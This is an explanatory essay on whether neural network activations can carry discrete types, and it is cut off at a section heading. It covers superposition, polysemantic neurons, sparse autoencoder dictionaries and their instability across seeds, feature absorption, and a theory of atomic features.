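# Superposition, Graded Representations and Discrete Types in Neural Networks

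## What would it mean for a network's internal states to have types?

A type system is the part of a programming language that sorts values into kinds, such as whole numbers, text and truth values, and determines which operations can be used on each kind. An artificial neural network is also a program, but training sets its numerical weights, often billions of them, and no programmer specifies what its intermediate results represent. These results are long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, have matched parts of these lists to recognisable properties of the input. Some of the matches look much like typed variables in ordinary code, and others look nothing like them. Whether a network's internal states can have types therefore depends partly on how networks work and partly on what counts as a type.

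### Activation vectors and features

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that work on the same inputs. Their outputs form the layer's activation vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron.

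A language model splits its text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and each layer computes one activation vector for every token position. In a transformer, the design behind current chat assistants, the vectors at each position form a running sum, called the residual stream, that starts with the token's initial encoding. Each component reads the sum so far and adds its own output to it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

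Suppose a neuron gives a large output whenever the current word is "blue" and stays near zero otherwise, and that changing its output by hand moves the model's text towards or away from blue things. Then, as Barez and colleagues put it, the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers have therefore turned to features, which are properties of the input that the network represents somewhere in activation space, whether or not any one neuron corresponds to them.

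The most common account of how a network stores features is the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and an activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, write this version of it as

$$h = b + \sum_i x_i W_i$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $b$ a constant offset, $W_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ its strength on the given input. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a toy case with two dimensions. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then the encoding of "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5].

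Researchers disagree about how much of a real network fits this formula. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because it allows for features that aren't directions. Lee and colleagues want narrower claims that specify the model, the layer, the feature, the set of inputs and how much error a linear read-out may make, so that the claims can be refuted. A type assignment that rests on linear features is subject to the same conditions, so it holds only for the specified model, layer, features and inputs, up to the stated error.

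### What a type does

The basic statement in a type system is the typing judgement. "$n : \text{Int}$" means that $n$ is an integer. A function has a type too: "$f : \text{Int} \to \text{String}$" means that $f$ takes an integer and returns a string, that is, a piece of text. One rule connects them:

$$\text{if } f : \text{Int} \to \text{String} \text{ and } n : \text{Int}, \text{ then } f(n) : \text{String}$$

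Let $f$ be a function that turns a number into its written digits. The type checker, the program that applies typing rules, can determine that $f(n)$ is text from the fact that $n$ is a number, without using its value. It rejects $f(\text{true})$ before the code runs, because "true" is a truth value and no rule covers applying $f$ to a truth value.

A trained network has no mechanism for rejecting inputs in this way. A layer multiplies any list of numbers of the right length, so the only type in the official sense is "list of so many numbers". If there are finer types, they have to show in how the network processes its states, and a wrong combination has to change what happens next, for example by producing garbled output or a signal that has no effect on later layers. In this looser sense, a crisp type system must meet three requirements.

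1. There is a definite list of types.
2. Membership is yes-or-no: a given value either has a given type or lacks it.
3. Types compose: the types of the parts fix the type of the whole, and ill-typed combinations get different treatment from well-typed ones.

The list is hard to write because the kinds that people would put on it may not be the kinds that the network uses. Lee and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who fitted linear probes to a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes are simple classifiers that read a property from activation vectors. Probes that sorted the pieces into black and white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but probes that sorted them into "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. Anyone who had started with "black"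 and "white" on the list would have concluded that the network's categories were blurred, when they only seemed so because the list had the wrong categories.

In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave a reason for requiring yes-or-no membership, as part of an argument against neural networks as models of the mind. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference works only if "rabbits" counts as the same in both premises, not merely as similar. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turn this requirement into a test. They require a procedure that maps internal states into a discrete space and applies in the same way to every instance of a concept. In their experiments, on networks that classify synthetic images, the procedure is a set of linear classifiers,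 each of which returns true or false for one concept, such as "horizontal layout". They then try these classifiers on image classes that weren't used to fit them. This last step provides most of the evidence, because it shows whether the same dividing line keeps working on new cases. A yes-or-no answer alone is weak evidence, since a classifier with a threshold gives one even for states that form a smooth continuum.

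*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) states the long-standing principle of composition, that the parts of a complex expression and the way they combine determine its meaning. A type system requires less, since only the type of the whole has to follow from the types of its parts. The weighted sum alone can't meet even this weaker requirement. McCoy and colleagues point out that addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would receive the same vector. A network that stored sentences this way could have the right types (animal and action) and assign every word to the correct one, but it would still lose which animal does the chasing. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks bind each element to its position before summing.

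Memorised answers can also imitate composition. Russin and colleagues recount a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred possible sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another has memorised each of the hundred sentences separately. Nobody can tell the two apart on those sentences. But if both learn a new name from a single sentence, only the speaker with the rule can use it with the other nine predicates. The same test works on networks, but it covers only half of the third requirement. A network could extend a new name to every predicate and still handle nonsense combinations exactly as it handles sensible ones, in which case it would have composition without anything like a type error.

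The definition of a type implies a further condition, beyond those listed above. A type governs which operations a value can enter, so the network's later computation must use the type; an outside observer's ability to read it off the state is not enough. Lee and colleagues separate two claims that the literature often conflates, that a feature is linearly readable from a layer and that later computation uses it. Probes support only the first. To support the second, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the output changes accordingly. Lovering and Pavlick found a gap of this sort in their image networks, which passed the tests for recognising and reusing concepts but failed the causal test, because erasing a concept from the state did not ruin performance, as expected, on the classes that depend on it. They leave open whether the failure comes from the networks or the tools;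 their erasing method removes only linear information.

### Amounts and degrees of belonging

A thermometer outside a window reads 19 degrees. The reading could have been any of a continuous range of values, but it is definitely a temperature, so it makes sense to subtract yesterday's reading from it and no sense to check its spelling. The temperature is a graded value, one that varies by degree while its type stays definite. The category "warm day" has graded membership, because days belong to it only to a degree. A 19-degree day belongs to it more than a 15-degree day does and less than a 25-degree day. Something that belongs to several kinds at once, such as a sofa bed, also has graded membership.

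Programming languages have types for graded values. Floating-point numbers are one example, and 0.3 belongs to that type as fully as 3.0 does. So continuous variation in a network's features does not by itself conflict with any of the three requirements. Graded membership, in which a state belongs to a type only to some degree, does conflict with the requirement that a state either belongs to a type or doesn't.

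A graded value and graded membership in a type are easy to confuse in a network, since either would appear as a coefficient between zero and its maximum. Halving the strength of "jump" in the earlier toy encoding of "dogs jump" gives the vector [2.3, 0.6]. The halved coefficient could represent an amount, such as a small hop rather than a leap, in which case the feature has a definite type and a graded value. It could mean that the word is only partly a jumping word, as "lurch" might be. It could also express confidence, if the word either is or isn't "jump" and the evidence so far is incomplete. McCoy and colleagues mention confidence as one possible reading of such weights, but they leave the weights out of their own analysis because in the cases they study a concept is either fully present or fully absent. The vector is the same on all three readings, and only the way later layers respond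 to it could distinguish them.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that the size of a feature's activation does not always reflect the amount of the property in the input. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) runs statistical tests on features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned list). By default, its method ignores the size of the activation, on the ground that this quantity is poorly understood.

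Networks do contain sharp internal boundaries. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* notes that a neuron's activation function can act as a threshold, dividing a feature's direction into regions. ReLU, for example, replaces negative inputs with zero, so everything below the threshold is lost and everything above it is passed on in proportion. This is close to yes-or-no membership combined with a graded value. However, many current models use smoother activation functions, so the point doesn't automatically apply to them.

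### Where a type could attach

The comparison between representations and types owes much to "Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming", a 2015 essay by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Two functions compose only if the output type of the first matches the input type of the second. Olah observed that layers are similar, because a layer does useful work only on data in the representation it has adapted to, and training brings neighbouring layers into agreement. He suggested, speculatively, that representations correspond to types. His idea concerns the whole activation vector at the boundary between two layers. This is less informative in a transformer, where all the components at one token position read from and write to the same residual stream. If the whole stream has a single type, that type doesn't distinguish among the stream's contents.

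Part of Olah's idea still holds in a more technical form. Yao and colleagues argue that vectors of equal length at different places in a network can obey different transformation laws, so a direction found at one place means nothing at another without an explicit map between them. They find a similar problem at a single place. Suppose someone rewrites a layer's activations in new units that double every number on the first axis. A displacement, such as the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen", also doubles on that axis, but a probe's weight on that axis must halve to keep the probe's reading the same. The displacement and the probe are lists of the same length, stored in the same format, but they are different kinds of object, and an analyst who treats one as the other makes a type error.

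A direction is therefore a more complicated candidate for carrying a type than it first appears. A neuron is simpler, but it is a poor choice because neurons are often polysemantic. A subspace, a flat part of activation space with two or more dimensions, suits properties that no single direction can represent. For example, the circle of weekdays needs a plane. A type could also belong to a region, with every state inside its boundary counting as an instance, or to the whole state at one position in a text, as in "this position holds the object of a verb".

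These choices give different meanings to the claim that a state is typed. With directions and subspaces, one activation vector can hold many typed values at once, as a database record has one field for a name and another for a date. With regions, or with the whole state, the vector itself has a type. Evidence for either kind of typing is not evidence for the other.

Cooper (2019), in *Representing Types as Neural Events*, starts instead from human cognition. He works with a theory on which perceiving something involves judging what type it is, so an agent who sees a tree judges that the object is of type Tree. The theory also has types for whole situations, such as one in which a boy hugs a dog. These are records with a labelled field for each participant and condition. If brains use such types, a finite network of neurons must be able to represent them, and Cooper accepts that the theory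 would otherwise be "empty". He responds by constructing, by hand, a representation of types as patterns of neural firing over time. The construction concerns what is possible in principle, and Cooper explicitly sets aside how a network could learn types from data.

### Two positions

On one view, nothing in a network with continuous, shared coding could count as a type. Two occurrences of the same word produce vectors that are close but almost never equal. Any boundary around "the states of this type" is drawn by the analyst, and the network does the same arithmetic on both sides of it. Russin and colleagues describe the older form of this objection, which is that symbolic programs are guaranteed to be able to reuse familiar parts in new combinations because they have constituents and variables by design, while standard networks have no such guarantee. One can take this as a defect in networks,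 as Fodor and Pylyshyn did, or take the success of recent models as a sign that intelligence never needed discrete kinds. In both cases, a full account of the network would describe its weights and activations, and types would add nothing to it.

On the opposing view, a network can have types even if it encodes them in continuous values. An ordinary computer's memory also consists of voltages and other continuous quantities, yet its programs have integers. McCoy and colleagues argue for a version of this view, proposing that the vectors of trained networks implicitly realise symbolic structure. When they replaced a network's own states with the output of an explicitly symbolic formula, its behaviour stayed largely the same. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves conceded that a neural network could implement a symbolic architecture but, as Lovering and Pavlick remark, did not say how to tell whether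 one had.

The comparison with voltages supports the second view less than it seems to. In a digital circuit, one band of voltages counts as 0 and another as 1, and engineers design every component so that settled signals stay out of the gap between them. In a trained network, nobody designs such gaps, so they exist only if training produces them. If training produces well-separated groups of states, and later layers treat the states within each group alike, the groups provide a basis for types. If it produces a continuum that later layers use at every point, a defender of types has to find another basis for the boundaries or drop the requirement that membership be yes-or-no.

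## Do shared neurons and superposition rule out types?

The simplest argument against types in a network is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes an illustrative neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The output of such a neuron has no single type. A value of 0.8 could mean that the text has mentioned Lisbon or that it contains a date, so the neuron's output alone doesn't determine which operation a later layer should apply.

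Neurons in real language models behave similarly. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters for neurons that detect compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. Many neurons distinguished a compound almost perfectly from phrases that share only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases.

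The researchers then added up the activations of three neurons that respond to "social security". Each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the three have little in common apart from "social security". Their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens that the researchers observed. Summing neurons measures activity along a direction in activation space. The argument from polysemantic neurons therefore rules out types attached to neurons, but not types attached to directions.

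Some neurons may carry a type on their own. Gurnee and colleagues found one that responds to French text. Setting it to zero in their smallest model increased the prediction error on French by 8 per cent and hardly changed it on other text. They caution that it is hard to prove such a neuron responds to only one thing, because a rare second trigger might never appear in the sample.

### Polysemanticity, distributed coding and superposition

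An appendix to the same paper distinguishes polysemanticity from two ideas that researchers often confuse with it. A feature has a distributed code if its direction involves several neurons. A layer has superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions can't all be at right angles. One neuron can demonstrate polysemanticity and one feature can demonstrate distributed coding, but demonstrating superposition requires counting the features across the layer.

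Suppose a layer has two neurons, feature A has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and feature B has the direction (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so multiplying each neuron's output by 0.71 and adding the results gives the strength of A, whatever the strength of B. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating such a code by 45 degrees restores one neuron per feature without any loss. The layer has polysemantic neurons and distributed features but no superposition, and the mixing does not rule out types because it is only a choice of coordinates.

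Distributed coding can also occur without polysemanticity. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model might represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Each neuron has one meaning, and the combination resembles an ordinary compound type.

They also imagine a layer of 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. This layer has superposition because it represents 200 features, but each feature involves only one neuron. Since a text is hardly ever both, a separate signal for the genre can determine which feature a neuron represents. Programming languages have a similar device called a tagged union, a value that may be a number or a piece of text, with a tag that indicates which. Even a polysemantic neuron could therefore have a definite type, as long as later layers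 use the genre signal as a tag.

Polysemantic neurons also appear in layers with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. In their survey of the field, Shi and colleagues describe experiments on such layers by Lecomte and colleagues (2024). Random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to one neuron, and the features stayed there after training. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much superposition and starting weights each contribute to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

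### Why features share dimensions

Superposition is the more serious challenge because it affects directions as well as neurons. Take the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis, leave out the constant offset and let every direction $W_i$ have length one. Reading feature $i$ as the dot product of its direction with the activation vector $h$ then gives

$$W_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j$$

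The first term is the correct strength. The second is interference, the false signal from other active features whose directions overlap with feature $i$'s.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated when a network accepts this drawback. They generated artificial features, each of which was zero on a fixed share of inputs (its sparsity) and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress the features into a narrow layer and then restore them using the same weights in reverse, an added constant (the bias) and a ReLU. Errors on important features counted more.

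With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between the benefit of storing another feature and the harm from interference. In a network without the ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile. The ReLU can make it worthwhile by removing some of the interference. If only one feature is active and the others' directions point away from it, the interference is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero without weakening the true signal. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it weakens the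 true signals too.

Shi and colleagues use a simple case to show why it matters that features are rarely active. Two yes-or-no features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, and each is active independently with probability $p$. Both features are read correctly unless both are active, in which case they cancel and both seem absent. The expected squared error is $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for storing one feature and always reporting the other as absent. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it. Sharing gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half.

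In the trained toy models, an extra feature switched abruptly between being absent, sharing a dimension and having its own as sparsity and importance varied. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the narrow layer, which makes its neurons meaningful units. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature as long as features were active at least about half the time. When features were active on 5 to 8 per cent of inputs, every neuron was polysemantic. Sharing thus depends on the data and the space available, at least in models this small. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

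The toy models also tended to overlap features that rarely occur together. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a ReLU-like function can easily tell a strong true signal from a weak false one when only one of two features is present, but getting both strengths right when both are present is much harder. Compound words avoid this problem because "social security" and "prime factors" can't end at the same token. The alternatives within a single type often exclude one another in the same way, so they can share dimensions without ever being active together.

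### When the state still determines membership

A network can represent three features as directions of length one that lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5. The network reads each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the state and replacing negative results with zero.

| Active features, each at strength 1 | State | Dot products | Readings |
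|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Features 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the read-out gives its correct strength, whatever that strength is. When two are active, the read-out identifies the right pair but gives half their true strengths. Feature 1 is fully present but reads 0.5 because of interference from feature 2. Someone who saw only that 0.5 might wrongly conclude that the state half belonged to feature 1's type. An apparent degree of membership can therefore result from how the state is read.

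When all three features are equally active, the state is the zero vector, just as it is when none are active. As Shi and colleagues note, no decoder can tell these two cases apart. The same problem affects other states, because raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the state unchanged. For example, strengths of (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) produce the same state as (1, 0, 0). So if all three features can be active at once, the state doesn't determine whether features 2 and 3 are present.

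Suppose we know the dictionary, the full list of feature directions (whether a network has only one correct dictionary is a separate question), and at most $k$ features are active at a time. Such collisions are then impossible if no combination of $2k$ or fewer directions sums to zero, except the trivial one with every strength at zero. This is because if two different patterns produced the same state, subtracting one from the other would give a nontrivial combination of at most $2k$ directions that sums to zero. Under this condition, each state therefore has only one possible set of active features.

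The three directions meet this condition for $k = 1$, since no two of them cancel, but fail it for $k = 2$, because features 1 and 2 at strength 1 give the same state as feature 3 at strength −1. The example still works with two active features because its strengths can't be negative, so restricting the values can make a dictionary work even when it fails the condition. Without such restrictions, $k$ can be at most half the number of dimensions when features outnumber dimensions, because any set with more directions than dimensions contains a combination that cancels.

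Even when the state determines the active set, the next layer may be unable to recover it. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of reading a state in which $k$ of $d$ features are active. A single linear map that reads every such combination accurately needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. A search for the sparsest combination that explains the state needs only about $k \log(d/k)$ dimensions, given a suitable dictionary. A network layer is much closer to a linear map followed by a threshold than to a search. A type has to govern later computation, so membership that only a search could recover would not be enough.

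Linear probes can also miss features that the network can read. In the survey's calculation for the two features that share one dimension, the best linear read-out explains only half of each feature's variation, however rare the features are. A ReLU read-out explains nearly all of it once they are rare.

### Why noise turns the condition into a tolerance

Zhao gives a similar rule of thumb, that the active features are recoverable if their number times the largest overlap between directions is small enough. He presents it as an intuition, because real activations are noisy and the dictionary isn't known in advance. Noise here is any part of the activation vector that the listed features don't account for. The earlier condition guarantees that different patterns produce different states, but those states may be so close that a small amount of noise can turn one into another.

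Suppose no two directions overlap by more than 0.05, at most four features are active and no strength exceeds 1. The reading for an absent feature is at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. The other three active features can lower a present feature's reading by at most 0.15, so its reading is at least its strength minus 0.15. One threshold can therefore separate present features from absent ones if every present feature is stronger than 0.35. If noise can shift each reading by up to 0.05 in either direction, the minimum strength rises to 0.45. Below that strength, this simple read-out can't guarantee a correct answer.

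Superposition therefore mainly makes it harder to meet the second of the three requirements for a crisp type system, yes-or-no membership. The first, a definite list of types, can still be met because the list may contain more types than the layer has dimensions. Membership can still be yes-or-no if few enough features are active, the active ones are strong enough and noise is low enough. Typing that depends on these conditions is approximate, and how often it fails depends on the inputs.

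Because of this dependence, an error rate measured on ordinary text may not hold for inputs designed to cause errors. A small change to the input can activate many overlapping directions at once, so that their interference adds up in the reading of one feature. Elhage and colleagues tested their toy models with changes no larger than a tenth of the average input. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable.

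### Computing with features that overlap

The third requirement, that types compose, is harder to meet because the network must compute with the features, not just store them. A typing rule works partly as a logical AND, because the function and its argument must both have the right type. If interference makes either condition seem true when it is false, the network treats an ill-typed combination as a well-typed one.

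Errors can also grow from step to step. A neuron can calculate AND by adding two readings, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with 0. If the readings should be 1 and 0, the correct answer is 0, but if interference raises them to 1.2 and 0.2, the neuron outputs 0.4. If a second AND neuron combines that 0.4 with a reading that should be 1 but has risen to 1.4, it outputs 0.8, which is closer to 1 (true) than to 0 (false), although the correct answer is still 0.

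A threshold at 0.5 after the first step would have removed the error by turning 0.4 back into 0, much as digital circuits restore voltages to their proper bands. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that works on this principle. Each neuron receives a random selection of the input features and becomes active only if at least two of them are present. A read-out checks for a particular pair by averaging all the neurons connected to both members. Other active features sometimes activate these neurons too, so correction layers alternate with the computing layers to reduce the resulting errors. The correction doubles the depth of the network and works on all but a negligible share of the permitted inputs, although the published argument for deep circuits is only a proof sketch. A construction by Adler and Shavit (2024) allows any number of steps without accumulating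 errors. Its basic form assumes that at most two input features are active. Allowing more makes the network larger, by a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of active features.

Calculating with features also takes more dimensions than storing them. Adler and Shavit proved that the number of dimensions needed to store a set of yes-or-no features grows with the logarithm of the number of features. If a network of fixed depth and numerical precision can be set up to calculate any of a large family of AND tasks, its width must grow at least with about the square root of the number of outputs. For a million features or outputs, ignoring constant factors, storage needs about 20 dimensions and calculation needs about 4,500. A layer may therefore be able to store many more types than the network can apply rules to.

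These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A successful probe doesn't show that training found them either, because Hänni and colleagues found that suitable layers with random weights already make the AND of every pair of features readable.

The evidence from trained networks is disputed. According to the survey, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. This network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the task's target outputs mixed the features together. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared.

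Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the experiment on an unmixed target. Trained to minimise squared error, the network served only half the features. When they raised errors to the fourth power instead, which penalises large errors much more heavily, it served all 100. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested.

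This is causal evidence that a trained network can calculate with overlapping codes and still treat each feature as a distinct item. However, the outputs were too weak, with slopes averaging about 0.81 of the correct value. The network also had only one computing layer and no correction step, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would produce the clean-up needed to apply typing rules one after another.

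## Is there one correct list of features that could serve as types?

The conditions for recovering active features from overlapping directions assume a known dictionary. For a real network, researchers must estimate the dictionary from activation vectors. The estimate can serve as a list of types only if it reflects the network rather than the method or chance differences between runs.

### How a sparse autoencoder proposes a list

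A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector $h$ and computes a strength for each of many candidate features:

$$x_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + c_i)$$

where $e_i$ is a learned list of weights and $c_i$ a learned constant. The decoder then rebuilds the vector with the weighted sum of the linear representation hypothesis, $\hat{h} = b + \sum_i x_i W_i$. Training brings $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping most strengths at zero. One way to do this is an L1 penalty, which adds a charge proportional to the sum of the strengths. Another is TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. After training, the directions $W_i$ are the proposed list, and researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

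The researcher chooses the length of the list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the originals. Many features had clear meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or brain science. But 2 per cent of the features in the smallest SAE and 65 per cent in the largest were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Excluding such dead features, the three lists still had roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million entries, so the count kept rising as the SAEs got larger.

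### Different seeds, different lists

An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the two SAEs' features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length one. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

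SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their features on the small model. SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30 per cent on the larger model, Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. The feature it was matched with in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss features that an analyst would want on the list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but doesn't provide a universal list of what the model uses.

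Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, training 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on a middle layer of GPT-2, an older language model. About 52 per cent of the features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. When the researchers replaced GPT-2's activations with rebuilt versions that lacked some of the features, leaving out stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than leaving out four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

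The unstable features of different runs also lay in much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 known features, 80 had directions spread through the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. The first group turned up in almost every run, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Similarly, two people who draw different axes on the same map will give different coordinates for the same place. Where this happens, the subspace is a better candidate for a type than any one direction in it. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

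A method can produce the same errors in every run, so stability alone doesn't make a list correct. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but the penalty distorts the list in a predictable direction. These SAEs also reconstructed the activations less accurately.

### Splitting and absorption

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that broad features split as dictionaries grow. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, recounts their example of a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE instead had separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described a related effect, absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate where a specific one does. For instance, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because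 "short" has its own feature.

Feature splitting leaves a choice between a coarse list and a fine one, and programming languages can use either. Feature absorption is a bigger problem. In a language with subtypes, every value of the narrow type also belongs to the broad one, so an operation that accepts dogs also accepts labradors. If the "dog" feature doesn't activate on labradors, it actually means "dogs other than labradors", and a rule for dogs attached to it will miss labradors.

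An L1 penalty produces this result because merging two features can lower the penalty. Suppose the network represents a labrador as the sum of a "dog" direction and a "labrador" direction, at right angles and each with strength 1. An SAE that uses both directions has a penalty of 2. It could instead learn one merged direction, halfway between them, and rebuild the same vector by using it with strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. The merged feature then activates on labradors, and the "dog" feature activates only on other dogs.

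Dorrell proves more generally that in a dictionary that is optimal under an L1 penalty, no feature is active only when another is, unless the two have the same direction. A "labrador" feature alongside a "dog" feature that covers all dogs breaks this condition, even if the network represents both categories. Splitting and absorption both satisfy it by turning the hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. If the number of features is unlimited, splitting continues until the dictionary has a separate feature for every direction in which the data lie from a central point, except for data close enough to that point to need no feature.

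To test the condition, Dorrell examined an SAE trained on GPT-2. Among 3,700 frequently active features, no pair violated the condition on text like the training data. Some pairs did violate it when the SAE processed French and German Wikipedia or computer code. For example, a feature that picked out French loan words in English text was active across most French text, including everywhere a certain grammatical feature was active. Whether two features look like a type and its subtype or like unrelated categories can therefore depend on the collection of text.

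These results weaken both the case for a definite list of features and the case against one. If the penalty forces broad categories out of the list, their absence is only weak evidence that the network lacks them.

### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a single correct list can exist even though SAEs disagree. They start from a postulate, a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. There is a fixed list of $M$ directions, the atomic features, and every activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most $K$ of them, with no negative strengths. The directions must also satisfy

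$$\left\lVert \sum_i v_i W_i \right\rVert \geq \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for every list of coefficients $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries, where $\gamma$ is a fixed positive number. This strengthens the earlier condition for telling active sets apart, because it also rules out combinations that come close to cancelling.

Their first theorem compares the atomic dictionary with any alternative that also represents every state exactly and satisfies the same condition on its directions. It assumes rich data, meaning that every set of $K$ features occurs together with sufficiently varied strengths. Then no alternative can represent every state with fewer than $K$ active features per input, and an alternative with the same $M$ and $K$ must contain the same features, though possibly in a different order. An alternative with fewer than $M$ features needs at least $2K$ active features for some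 inputs.

The case $K = 1$ shows where the doubling comes from. Every state lies along one of $M$ directions, so a rival dictionary with $M - 1$ directions must lack at least one of them. It can represent states along a missing direction only by combining two or more of its own. For larger $K$, the proof links each atomic feature to the rival directions needed to rebuild it. If the rival dictionary never uses $2K$ or more directions at once, each atomic feature can be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival dictionary must have at least $M$ directions.

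The theorem allows some alternatives. A larger dictionary may exist, but it can't use fewer active features, and a smaller one may exist, but it would need twice as many active features. The atomic list is the only correct one in the sense that no other list is as economical.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the role of rich data with a person who has always seen trees and sidewalks together and invents the word "sidewalktree" for them. The word saves space until a tree appears alone and the speaker has to say something like "sidewalktree without sidewalk", which takes as many words as naming the two things separately. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together, the data would give no reason to prefer two words over one.

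### Recovering the list piece by piece

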